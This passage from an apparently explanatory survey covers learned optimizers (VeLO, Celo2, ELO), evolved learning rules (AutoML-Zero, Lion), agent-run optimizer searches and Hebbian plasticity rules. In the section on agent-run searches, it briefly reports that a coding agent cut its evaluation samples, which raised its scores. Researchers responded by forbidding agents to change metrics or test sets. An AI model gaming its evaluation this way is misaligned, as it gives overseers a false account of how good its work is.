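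Default Adam was much faster than VeLO on training loss, which VeLO's meta-training was meant to minimize. However, the protocol favours optimizers that finish early. Adam's schedule ended at 75% of a reference step count, whereas VeLO, when given the full run length, can leave its largest improvement for the end. Giving VeLO the shorter length did not help overall, since it then reached the Criteo target but missed the OGBG one. Rezk and colleagues conclude that users must tune the run length as a hyperparameter. That is right, although the same is true of any optimizer with a learning-rate schedule.

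VeLO's good validation scores are harder to interpret. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of these networks overfit, so an optimizer that fits the training data less closely can do better on held-out data. They also note that VeLO is slower per step and completes fewer steps in the time limit, which acts like early stopping. But slowness cannot be the whole explanation, because VeLO also did better on ImageNet at an equal number of steps, with a validation accuracy of 72.9% against Adam's 69.8%. Its training loss there was more than twice Adam's. On OGBG, by contrast, VeLO had the lowest training loss of the six optimizers and the highest validation loss, although its average precision was close to the best. Both results are consistent with overfitting, and neither shows that VeLO is biased toward solutions that generalize better at a given training loss. A run with optimized hyperparameters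 reached 77.4% on ImageNet, well above VeLO.

Rezk and colleagues did not rerun the 83 tasks, so those speedups may well be real. But they chose four workloads close to VeLO's meta-training tasks, and the speedups did not appear even there. None of the four involves a language model, so the results neither confirm nor refute the failures that VeLO's developers found on large language models.

### Making steps independent of width

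Learned optimizers can fail on larger models partly because weight updates that suit a narrow layer can be far too large for a wide one. Suppose a unit sums $n$ inputs of size one, and the optimizer moves every weight by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the output. The output then changes by $\eta n$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the change is about 0.03 in a layer of width 32 and about 2 in a layer of width 2,048.

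The maximal update parameterization, or μP, addresses this by scaling the initial weights and step sizes with width, so that one update changes each layer's outputs by a similar amount at any width. With Adam, the learning rate of hidden layers is divided by $n$. In 2024, Benjamin Thérien and colleagues applied μP to learned optimizers and called the result μLO. The learned network no longer has to learn from its meta-training tasks how steps should shrink with width. μP helps with width specifically and doesn't determine how the optimizer should behave late in a long run.

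### Celo2: learn the direction, set the size by hand

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, solved much of the size problem by leaving less to the learned network. Its predecessor, Celo, learned a step-size schedule as well as an update rule, which they blame for its failure on large tasks. In Celo2, the user sets the learning rate and its schedule, as with Adam. Each step works as follows:

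1. Update the running averages. There are three of the gradient, with memories of roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and one of its square, plus averages over the rows and columns of each weight matrix.
2. Turn these averages, the current gradient and the weights themselves into features. Divide each feature by its root mean square (RMS), which measures the typical size of its entries.
3. For each weight, pass the features through a small network with two hidden layers of eight units. The network returns one number, the proposed change.
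4. Orthogonalize the matrix of proposed changes with five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, as Muon does.
5. Divide the result by its RMS, so that a typical entry has size one. Call this $\Delta p_t$.
6. Update the weights $p_t$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ and weight decay $\alpha$:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \eta_t\,\Delta p_t - \eta_t\,\alpha\,p_t .$$

Suppose the network outputs a 2×2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Exact orthogonalization turns both diagonal entries into 1, and dividing by the RMS then turns them into 1.41. Diagonal entries of 200 and 1 would give the same result. The network therefore determines the directions in which a matrix moves but has almost no effect on how far it moves in each. This restriction also makes it possible to prove bounds on the rule. In the language-model tests, the learned rule updates only part of the model, because AdamW updates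 the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and one-dimensional parameters such as biases.

Meta-training Celo2 took 4.5 hours on one GPU, compared with roughly three million chip-hours for VeLO. It used four image-classification tasks with images shrunk to 8×8 pixels, horizons of 100 to 2,000 steps and persistent evolution strategies. Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, by their count a million times larger than the models in meta-training, on about 13 billion tokens. Celo2 stayed stable and reached a lower loss than both AdamW and VeLO. It also worked when training an image transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest meta-training horizon, and roughly matched AdamW on Atari games, where VeLO's progress stalled.

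A version of the learned optimizer without orthogonalization reached a validation loss of 3.81 on a language model with 30 million parameters. Removing the RMS division raised the loss to 3.96, and removing the random rescaling of weights during meta-training raised it to 4.42. VeLO's meta-training used the same kind of rescaling, and this result supports the idea that such variety in meta-training helps a rule transfer.

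With Celo2, the user has to tune the learning rate again, whereas VeLO's main attraction was that it needed no such tuning. The best learning rate for Celo2 fell from about 0.0005 at 30 million parameters to 0.00002 at 1.3 billion, and AdamW's fell even more steeply.

### How much does the learned part add?

Muon is a more informative baseline for Celo2 than AdamW because Celo2 borrows Muon's orthogonalization. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Muon ended with a validation loss of 3.35636 and default Celo2 with 3.36785. Multiplying Celo2's steps by 0.2, as the Muon baseline did with its own, lowered its loss to 3.35588. The only remaining difference was that Muon orthogonalized momentum and Celo2 orthogonalized the output of a learned network. Replacing momentum with the network therefore lowered the final loss by about 0.0005, which could easily be noise. Celo2 had the lower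 loss for most of the run, so the learned part may still speed up early training.

Orthogonalization also takes time, so an optimizer that reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps is not always faster. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two small image transformers. At equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. At equal training time, AdamW was ahead on both language models, because Muon's optimizer calls took more than half of the time. The study used a basic implementation on a single GPU and cites work on an 8-billion-parameter model where the slowdown was much smaller. Celo2 needs more memory than Adam, and its developers report a runtime about 1.3 times as long.

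### ELO: practice on later parts of the run

Meta-training normally starts each inner run from random weights, so the optimizer is trained far more on early steps than on late ones. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) changed this in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* with a method called ELO. After each inner run, ELO saves the model and the optimizer's memory from the step with the lowest loss. The next run starts from this saved state with probability 0.8 and from random weights otherwise. Repeated restarts can extend a training path to tens of thousands of steps even though no single run exceeds 2,000.

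A novice optimizer that starts from such late states makes errors that accumulate, and in their tests this alone destabilized meta-training. They therefore added an expert, a designed optimizer such as Muon. At each inner step, both optimizers propose new weights, $\theta^{E}$ from the expert and $\theta^{O}$ from the learned optimizer, and the model moves to a mixture:

$$\theta_{n+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta^{E}_{n+1} + \alpha\,\theta^{O}_{n+1}.$$

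During meta-training, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, and the meta-objective likewise shifts gradually from imitating the expert to lowering the task loss. The imitation score weights the direction and length of the step separately, and weights of 0.7 on direction and 0.3 on length worked best. Muon was the best expert for Celo2's architecture, and Adam was best for an older network that handles each parameter separately.

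ELO helped the older network most. It raised the accuracy of an ImageNet transformer trained with that network from 32.1% to 75.2%, slightly above AdamW's 74.0%, and of one trained with Celo2 from 75.9% to 76.4%. In language modelling, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower validation loss than Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, it did better than plain Celo2 but worse than Muon. Huang and colleagues state that their learned optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They meta-trained on only four tiny image tasks, and they suggest larger meta-training or a combination with μP but have tried neither.

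Celo2 already used Muon's orthogonalization, and ELO makes it rely on Muon even more by having it imitate Muon's steps at the start of meta-training. Celo2's success with ELO is therefore better evidence that meta-training can refine a good hand-designed optimizer than that it can find a good one on its own.

### Recombining old gradients

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) restricts the learned network in a different way. The update is a weighted sum of past gradients, averaged over separate time spans, and the network chooses the weights for groups of up to 256 parameters at a time. Meta-training took less than one GPU-hour.

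Its tests provide little evidence about large models. Both language models had just two layers, and Adam ran at its default learning rate. When the learned optimizer updated every parameter, it did worse than Adam on both models, with validation losses of 3.889 against 3.815 and 4.299 against 4.268. When Adam updated the embeddings and output layer and the learned optimizer updated the rest, the combination beat Adam alone on both. On one of the models, swapping the two optimizers' roles also beat Adam alone, by a similar margin. The benefit on that model may come partly from mixing two optimizers, or from effective step sizes that suited the model better than Adam's default.

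### What large developers use

Hand-designed optimizers still dominate in practice, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Adam and its variants have long been the standard for large models, and Muon is the most prominent newer alternative. In 2025, the team behind the Kimi language models published a version of Muon for large-scale training, which Moudgil and colleagues used as their baseline.

Learned optimizers are not yet ready for this kind of use. The largest language model on which one has beaten a tuned AdamW in these studies has 1.3 billion parameters, while the full GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. At 1.3 billion, the best learned optimizer still lost to Muon, so a developer who already uses Muon has little reason to switch. Continued training is also largely untested. Celo2's network does not take the planned run length as an input, which removes one obstacle VeLO faced, but its language-model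 tests, like ELO's, all started from random weights.

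## What do searches over programs find?

Researchers can also search for a learning rule in the form of a short program or formula, called a symbolic rule. People can read such a rule, delete the parts that do nothing and sometimes prove theorems about it. In 1994, Bengio and colleagues evolved one for a network of four neurons, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Programs change in discrete steps, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, so the outer loop has no gradient to follow and works by trying candidates and keeping the better ones.

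### How AutoML-Zero works

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, evolved complete learning algorithms, including the model. Each candidate is a program with three parts:

- Setup runs once, usually to give the memory its starting values.
- Predict reads the inputs of one example and writes a prediction.
- Learn receives the right answer and may change anything in memory.

The memory consists of numbered slots for single numbers, vectors and matrices. No slot is predefined as a weight or a learning rate, so its role depends on how the instructions use it.

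To score a program, the framework runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples one at a time, and then runs only Predict on validation examples. The score is the median result over several tasks. Because it is based on validation examples, a program can score higher by generalizing better, whereas VeLO's meta-objective measured only the training loss.

The instructions come from a list of 65 operations that a student might meet before calculus, such as arithmetic, trigonometry, matrix products, averages and random numbers. The list has no operation for taking derivatives, but it includes the step function, which returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. This function is the derivative of a ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, so a search can get that derivative from a single instruction.

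Evolution then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a population of 100 to 1,000 programs, usually empty ones.
2. Draw ten programs at random and choose the one with the best score. This is tournament selection.
3. Copy the winner and, nine times out of ten, mutate the copy. A mutation inserts or deletes one instruction, randomizes all the instructions in one of the three parts, or changes one argument, such as a constant or a memory address.
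4. Add the copy to the population, remove the oldest program and repeat from step 2.

Removing the oldest program and not the worst means that a lucky score disappears in time unless the program's descendants also do well.

Many mutations don't affect a program's predictions, for example because they add an instruction that writes to a slot no other instruction reads. Real and colleagues therefore run each new program on ten training and ten validation examples and turn its 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the new one gets the same score without a full evaluation. This made the search four times faster. The duplicate stays in the population because its unused instructions may matter after a later mutation.

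The largest experiments used 10,000 processor cores, and a typical run lasted five days. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, that comes to at least about ten trillion programs, including duplicates.

The search needs this scale because programs that learn well are extremely rare. For linear regression, Real and colleagues generated random programs and counted those that beat a linear model trained by gradient descent. About one in ten million did, even though they allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of each part. Evolutionary search found such programs about five times as often, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

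### Did evolution rediscover backpropagation?

Real and colleagues report that evolution discovered two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. The run behind this claim had a lot of help:

- The labels came from random "teacher" networks with two layers and ReLU units, which guaranteed that a program of this form could solve the tasks.
- The search could use only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. There were three for Predict and eight for Learn, including the step function.
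- The length of each part was fixed, with three instructions for Predict, exactly as many as the network needs.

The number of tasks also mattered. With a single task, evolution produced a program that already contained the teacher's weights, so it had nothing to learn. With up to 100 tasks, each with a different teacher, no fixed weights could fit every task, and the evolved program learned the weights from data.

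This program computes $h = Wx$ for the hidden layer and predicts $\hat y = u \cdot \max(0,h)$. With the error $\delta = y - \hat y$, it changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,\delta\,\bigl(u \odot H(h)\bigr)\,x^\top, \qquad \Delta u = \eta\,\delta\,H(h),$$

where $H$ is the step function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first formula is exactly a gradient step on half the squared error. It passes the error back through the second-layer weights $u$ to the first layer, as backpropagation does. The second formula is only approximate. Gradient descent would use $\max(0,h)$ where the program uses $H(h)$, so the program moves every active unit's weight by the same amount, however strongly the unit responds.

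This small difference can change the solution. Suppose we freeze the first layer and, as in the two-weight example, two hidden units output 1 and 2 and the right answer is 5. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at $(1,2)$. The evolved formula, with a small enough learning rate, ends at $(5/3,\,5/3)$, as sign descent does. Someone who knew only that the program "implements backpropagation" would predict the wrong solution.

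### The open search

For their main experiments, Real and colleagues dropped most of these restrictions. Each task was to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, with each image compressed by a random projection to between 8 and 256 numbers. Populations started from empty programs, and Predict and Learn could vary in length and each choose from 58 operations. Half of the processes searched on MNIST digits, which made the populations more diverse.

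On pairs of classes held out from the search, the winning program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent in 13 of 20 runs. After a random search retuned its constants, the best program reached 84.06% accuracy on full-size images, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression. Both baselines had the same total compute for tuning. The program also outperformed them on two-class tasks from three other image datasets.

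The best program is a bilinear model with no hidden layer. It adds random noise $n$ to the input to get $a = x+n$, subtracts the same noise to get $b = x-n$, and computes the score $a^\top W b$, a sum of products of pairs of inputs weighted by the entries of $W$. Its Learn function adds a normalized version of the gradient step $\delta\,ab^\top$ to $W$, where $\delta$ is the error. The published formula divides this step by its own norm, which would cancel the size of the error and leave only its sign. The raw evolved code instead divides by the norm of a product of input vectors, so a large error still causes a large step.

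At test time, the program uses the sum of all the weight matrices from training, which classifies the same way as their average. Predict ends by loading this sum into the slot for $W$, and Learn begins by restoring the current weights. The swap has no effect during training because the two parts alternate, but Learn never runs during validation, so the sum stays in place. Evolution thus produced a program that uses different weights for training and testing, although the framework has no instruction for this.

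To see which features mattered, Real and colleagues removed them one at a time and retuned the constants. Validation accuracy fell by 4.11 points without the summed weights, 1.46 without the bilinear form, 1.20 without normalization and 0.16 without the noise.

They then changed the tasks to see whether different rules would evolve. These searches started from the two-layer network of the teacher experiment, with 30 runs for each condition and 30 for its control:

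| Condition (control) | Feature that evolved | Runs with it | Control runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples (800) | Random noise added before the ReLU | 8 | 0 |
| 10 passes over the data (100) | A learning rate that shrinks during training | 30 | 3 |
| Ten classes (two) | A learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 | 0 |

The noise resembles dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting by turning off random units during training. Dropout helps most when data are scarce, so it makes sense that some runs found the noise, but 22 of the 30 runs with scarce data did not. The shrinking learning rate came from an instruction that replaces the rate with its arctangent at every step. In the published example, this reduces the rate from 0.37 to about 0.014 over 8,000 steps. Although the programs are readable, Real and colleagues don't know why searches on ten-class tasks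 reliably lead to a learning rate based on the weights.

Other features are accidents of the search tasks. Some programs used the norm of a vector as the learning rate because it happened to work well on small inputs. On larger images the norm changed and accuracy could collapse. Real and colleagues repaired such programs by finding the line responsible and replacing it with a tunable constant. A similar coincidence in the weights of an LSTM would be harder to find and fix.

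### Is gradient learning an attractor?

AutoML-Zero supports only a weaker version of the claim that open-ended searches keep arriving at gradient descent. If the full claim were true, rules that nobody designed might share gradient descent's implicit bias, and much of the existing theory would apply to them.

The teacher experiment is weak evidence on this question, because the labels, the operations and the program lengths all favored one answer. The open search is better evidence, but it found an easy gradient. The bilinear model is linear in its weights, so its gradient is the error times a product of the inputs, and no error has to pass back through a layer. Counting how many of the 20 winners computed a gradient would be more informative than looking at one winner.

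The framework also excludes many alternatives. Programs in the open search had 14 vector slots and 3 matrix slots, which leaves little room for methods that store the training examples and compare new ones with them. The search stopped any program that took more than four times as long as a plain network trained by gradient descent. Real and colleagues acknowledge that their search space has an implicit bias. For instance, programs handle one example at a time, which rules out techniques that work on batches, and they have no loops, so each layer of a deep network has to evolve separately.

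Success also depended heavily on compute. In a smaller test that allowed only the operations of a gradient-trained network, 53% of runs on 1,000 processes produced a program more accurate than such a network, compared with 10% of runs on 100 processes and none on 10.

There is, however, a mathematical reason to expect some agreement with the gradient. A small change $\Delta w$ in the weights changes the loss by about $g\cdot\Delta w$, so any rule that reliably lowers the loss in small steps must move against the gradient on average. This is a loose requirement. Gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent all meet it, and they reached three different solutions in the two-weight example. Even if every successful rule turned out to be gradient-like in this sense, that would not determine its implicit bias. (Plasticity rules, which get no gradient to start from, offer a separate test.)

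### How evolution found Lion

Other searches have taken the gradient as given and looked only for a rule that turns it into an update. In 2017, Irwan Bello and colleagues' Neural Optimizer Search used reinforcement learning to assemble update formulas from fixed inputs, such as the gradient and its running average. The search could combine these inputs but could not change how the averages accumulate. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues tested two of the formulas it found, PowerSign and AddSign. An image transformer reached 78.95% accuracy on ImageNet with PowerSign and 78.50% with AddSign, compared with 80.12% with AdamW.

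Chen and colleagues ran a search that could also change how the averages are computed. Each program receives the weights, the gradient, the scheduled learning rate and two memory variables, and returns an update and new values for the memory. It can use about 45 mathematical functions. Like AutoML-Zero, the search used tournaments, removal of the oldest program and three kinds of mutation, but it always started from AdamW. Good optimizers are rare in this space too. The best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

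Candidates trained tiny image and language transformers for up to 20 minutes on one chip and were again scored by performance on validation data. Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only a tenth needed evaluation because the rest duplicated earlier ones. The searches used about 3,000 TPU-days in total, roughly a fortieth of what VeLO used, though on different chips.

Programs could overfit to these tiny tasks. In many runs, scores kept rising on the search tasks while performance on a task about 500 times larger started to fall. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on larger and larger tasks and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

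The program that led to Lion needed cleaning up. About 70% of the statements in a typical late program had no effect, and software removed these automatically. In what remained, the program first capped the length of the gradient $g$ and took its arcsine. With $v$ for the stored average, the core was

$$m = 0.9\,v + 0.1\,g, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = 1.109\,m - 0.109\,g, \qquad \text{update} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}}.$$

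The last formula is the sign of $m$. Chen and colleagues dropped the cap and the arcsine because results were no worse without them. They then merged the first two formulas into one running average, describing the constants as roughly 0.9 and 1.1 and their product as roughly 0.99. With the unrounded constants, the average becomes $v_{\text{new}} \approx 0.998\,v + 0.002\,g$. A factor of 0.998 averages over about 500 steps, compared with about 100 for 0.99. The published default therefore seems to come partly from rounding and partly from the evolutionary search.

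The final rule, with weight decay $\lambda$, is

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\bigl(\operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda w_t\bigr), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t,$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. It stores one number per weight, compared with Adam's two.

Suppose a weight of 0.5 has stored momentum 0.02 and receives a new gradient of $-0.3$, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and $\lambda = 0.1$. Then $c = 0.9\times0.02 - 0.1\times0.3 = -0.012$, whose sign is $-1$. The weight becomes $0.5 - 0.0001\times(-1 + 0.05) = 0.500095$, and the momentum becomes $0.99\times0.02 - 0.01\times0.3 = 0.0168$. The new gradient reversed the step but reduced the long-term average only slightly. Because that average stayed positive, a rule that used its sign would have moved the weight the other way.

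Using two separate averaging factors helped. On the same image transformer, Lion reached 80.77%, while versions with a single factor of 0.9 or 0.99 reached 79.54% and 79.90%. Hand-designed optimizers had already used the sign operation, including with momentum. The search added a second averaging factor, so Lion is better described as an improved sign descent than as a new kind of optimizer. Theorists have since worked out which constrained problem Lion solves when it uses weight decay.

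Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space is biased towards existing first-order methods and lacks the functions needed for advanced second-order ones. Their searches also found programs resembling the published optimizers AdaGrad and AdaBelief. As in AutoML-Zero, search tasks with less data were more likely to produce programs with better regularization.

Some evidence suggests that Lion reaches different solutions from AdamW. In one comparison without strong data augmentation, an image transformer trained with Lion had a higher training loss (0.75 against 0.61) but also a higher validation accuracy (77.44% against 75.48%). Adding random noise to the weights raised the Lion model's loss to 1.37 and the AdamW model's to 3.74. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Lion reached a flatter minimum. But the two models had different training losses, and the same noise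 disturbs a network less if its weights are larger, so the comparison does not isolate the implicit bias of Lion's update rule. On language models with up to 7.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) between Lion and Adafactor.

### Searches run by language models

In newer searches, a language model proposes the changes that random mutation used to make. It can draw on published research and on the results of earlier attempts, so it needs far fewer trials. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent proposes a hypothesis, another writes candidate optimizers, a third compiles and tests them, and a fourth reviews the results. The agents write in a small language made for optimizers, and its compiler rejects invalid programs before any training. If the search gets stuck, the reviewing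 agent can request new operations built from existing ones.

The winning optimizer, RS-MR, applies to weight matrices, while AdamW updates everything else. It keeps a running average of the gradient and orthogonalizes it, as Muon does, with three additions:

- It first rescales each row of the average to a common size.
- It divides the update by a damping factor. Before a final clip, this factor always lies between 1.15 and 1.3, so it does little more than rescale the learning rate.
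- It divides the matrix into blocks and shrinks the update for blocks where it disagrees with the current gradient, or where the running average has disagreed with recent gradients.

In the final test, Li and colleagues trained a language model with 1.1 billion parameters for 3,000 steps, on about 3 billion tokens. The loss, in bits per byte of text (lower is better), was 0.7984 for RS-MR, 0.8029 for Muon, 0.8984 for AdamW and 0.9201 for Lion.

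The 0.57% gain over Muon is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or baseline tuning, and they picked RS-MR on the same benchmark they report. Nine other discovered programs also beat Muon, so picking the best one cannot explain the whole gain. But damping and block-wise shrinking both make the steps smaller, and a lower learning rate might have helped Muon too. It is also unclear how much the four roles contributed, since the appendix describes the top ten programs as discoveries of OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search tool.

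*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide to research with AI agents, describes giving a coding agent the open question of whether Muon could improve if it used as much memory as AdamW. The agent worked for over 20 hours without intervention and ran more than 40 experiments on a language model with 124 million parameters, changing one thing at a time. It found two improvements. Normalizing the momentum before orthogonalization lowered perplexity by about 3%, and adding weight decay lowered it by about 2%. Together they lowered perplexity by about 5% compared with Muon and 8% compared with AdamW, and the gain held up across random seeds and a wider sweep of settings.

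By those figures, AdamW's perplexity was only about 3% higher than Muon's. In the OPTScientist test, it was about 30% higher, assuming a token averages four bytes. The models and run lengths differ, but a gap ten times as large suggests that AdamW's settings were poor in that test. Lion's may have been poor too, since Chen and colleagues typically gave it a tenth of AdamW's learning rate.

Zimmer and colleagues do not find the gain from weight decay surprising, because it is a standard technique that the agent's starting code lacked for Muon. They do not claim that the agent's combination is new, and they name three other papers that add normalization to Muon. They also note that they tested only one architecture and one dataset.

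Agents of this kind can also cheat in ways that random mutation inside a fixed framework cannot. In earlier work, Zimmer and colleagues saw an agent reduce the number of evaluation samples "to speed up evaluation", which also improved its scores. They now forbid agents to change metrics or test sets. OPTScientist relies on a fixed compiler and evaluator.

Both searches arrived at normalizing before orthogonalizing. This may help because practical Muon orthogonalizes only approximately. For the earlier matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, the approximation missed the exact ratio of 1:1, but rescaling each row to length one makes the ratio 1:1 before orthogonalization begins. The agreement between the searches is weak evidence that this is the best direction to explore, because language models learn from the same literature, in which normalization is a popular addition to Muon, and Zimmer and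 colleagues had asked their agent specifically about improving Muon.

The optimizers from both searches are therefore close to published ones, as Lion was to sign descent. This makes their implicit bias easier to guess, because the results on Muon and the spectral norm are a starting point. But those results may not carry over, since they are sensitive to details as small as Muon's stability constant, and shrinking selected blocks of the update is a much larger change.

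## What do learned plasticity rules do without a supplied gradient?

Lion and VeLO both receive a gradient from backpropagation, whereas a plasticity rule uses only the signals available at each connection. Plasticity rules are therefore a cleaner test of whether a search that starts without the gradient will find it anyway.

A simple rule of this kind computes the change to a weight $w$ as a weighted sum:

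$$\Delta w = \theta_1\,xy + \theta_2\,x + \theta_3\,y + \theta_4 + \theta_5\,xe + \theta_6\,y^2 w .$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the activities of the neurons before and after the connection, and $e$ is a feedback signal that reaches the second neuron. The outer loop learns the coefficients $\theta$. Studies differ in which terms they include, and some replace the sum with a small neural network.

Gradient descent fits this form too. The gradient for a weight is $xe$ when $e$ is the rate at which the loss rises with the receiving neuron's total input. In the two-weight example, the gradient was $(w_1+2w_2-5)\cdot(1,2)$, so the bracket is $e$ and $(1,2)$ are the inputs. Setting $\theta_5=-\eta$ and every other coefficient to zero therefore gives exactly gradient descent. Backpropagation is non-local only in how it calculates $e$ for hidden neurons, which it does by carrying errors back from the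 output through the network's own weights. What a plasticity rule does therefore depends heavily on what it uses for $e$, if anything.

### Hebbian learning and Oja's rule

In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons gets stronger when one repeatedly helps make the other fire. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) gives the simplest version of this rule as $\Delta w = \eta\,xy$, the first term of the sum above.

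A neuron that adds up its weighted inputs, with weights $(1,0)$ and inputs $(1,2)$, has an output of 1. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$, the Hebbian update is $0.1\times1\times(1,2)=(0.1,\,0.2)$, so the weights become $(1.1,\,0.2)$ and the output for the same inputs rises to 1.5. Each further presentation multiplies the output by 1.5 again, so it reaches about 58 after ten updates and continues to grow without limit.

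Oja's rule, which Erkki Oja published in 1982, adds a term that shrinks the weights when the output is large:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,y\,(x - y\,w).$$

In the same example, the first update is $0.1\times1\times[(1,2)-(1,0)]=(0,\,0.2)$, so the weights become $(1,\,0.2)$ and the output rises to 1.4. With more presentations, the weights settle at about $(0.45,\,0.89)$ and the output at 2.24.

The weights stay bounded because a small step changes their squared length by about $2\eta\,y^2(1-\lVert w\rVert^2)$. This change is positive when the length is below one and negative when it is above one, so the length moves towards one if the learning rate is small enough for the inputs. If the inputs average to zero, the weights end up pointing along the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most.

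In the example, Oja's rule produces weights that point in the same direction as gradient descent's solution, $(1,2)$. But the neuron outputs 2.24 instead of the right answer, 5, because the rule never receives that answer. Hebb's and Oja's rules respond only to patterns in the inputs, so information about a task must come from another source.

### Gradients in the outer loop only

When a plasticity rule receives no gradient, the outer loop may supply the guidance instead. It can use labels and rewards to choose the rule, and it can use gradients by differentiating through the whole inner run, as for learned optimizers. The finished rule trains new networks without labels, rewards or gradients, so "gradient-free" often describes only the inner loop.

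Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, used labels to find a rule that learns from unlabelled data. Hand-designed unsupervised methods optimize a substitute goal, such as reconstructing the input, that is meant to produce useful features. In one of the paper's tests, a standard model of this type kept improving on its own objective while its features became worse for classification. So the researchers scored the rule directly on how useful its features were, by fitting a linear model to the features of a few labelled examples and measuring how well it predicted the labels of others.

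The rule attaches a small neural network to every neuron in the network being trained, and all the small networks share the same parameters. Each one receives its neuron's activity and a signal from the layer above. The rule computes each weight change from the outputs of the small networks at the two ends of the connection. Signals travel backwards through a separate set of weights. The rule isn't strictly local, because it also uses batch statistics and some information from other neurons to keep neurons from duplicating each other.

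The outer loop ran stochastic gradient descent on 512 workers for about eight days. The inner networks were fully connected, with two to five layers of 64 to 512 units. They trained on CIFAR-10, subsets of ImageNet and pictures of letters, all at 16×16 pixels or less with the pixel order scrambled.

Metz and colleagues tested the features on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images, using ten labelled examples per class. The rule beat a variational autoencoder, a randomly initialized network with a trained output layer, and ordinary supervised training on the same labelled examples. It also worked on networks with up to 11 layers or 10,000 units per layer. The rule transferred much less well to text. On film reviews, a version from 30 hours into meta-training beat random features by almost 10%, but after 200 hours the rule had become specialized to images and did poorly.

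### Learning to walk without a reward

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used no feedback signal at all in the inner loop. Their rule is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(A\,xy + B\,x + C\,y + D),$$

and each connection has its own values of $\eta$, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. A simulated four-legged robot starts with random weights, which then change at every time step as it moves. The outer loop is an evolution strategy that scores each set of coefficients by how far the robot walks in 1,000 steps, but the robot's network never receives this score.

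They evolved the coefficients on two robot bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg, then tested them on a third with a damaged left front leg. For comparison, they used the same method to evolve a network with fixed weights.

| Body | Used in the outer loop | Distance with plastic weights | Distance with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
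| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

The fixed network walked further on the bodies it had evolved for but failed on the new one. These results are from the best solutions in a single evolutionary run, and performance on the new body varied a lot. Najarro and Risi don't know why only some of the evolved rules generalize.

The network can learn to walk without a signal of whether it is walking, partly because the coefficients can store a great deal about the task. The network has 28 inputs, layers of 128 and 64 units, and 8 outputs, which makes 12,288 connections and 61,440 coefficients, or five per connection. The weights reached good values within 30 to 80 time steps and recovered after a third of them had been set to zero. Both results suggest that the rule moves this particular network towards a solution stored in the coefficients and adjusts it using the robot's sensory input.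 That is a narrower ability than learning a new task. A rule with separate coefficients for each connection also can't be applied directly to a network of another size.

In a second task, a car-racing game, the plastic networks each had 91,328 plastic weights and 456,640 coefficients. They scored 872 on average, while fixed networks scored 711. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, had scored 865 in earlier work.

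In the later *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024), every connection does receive the reward. All connections share one small recurrent network that updates them, so the number of coefficients no longer depends on the number of connections. The rule can also add and remove connections, which helped with balancing a pole and searching for food whose location changed. But the networks had only 32 or 64 neurons, and the food search took place on a line of five cells.

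### Sending an error backwards

To learn from labels, a network with hidden layers needs some way to send information about output errors back to its hidden neurons. In *Meta-Learning Bidirectional Update Rules*, Sandler, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2021) gave each neuron two or more numbers instead of one. Backpropagation is a special case in which one number is the neuron's activity and the other is the gradient. In the general version, a few small matrices determine how these numbers mix in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. Every neuron uses the same matrices, which Sandler and colleagues call a genome. The label enters at the output layer as 1 for the correct class and $-1$ for the others, so the inner loop doesn't need a loss function.

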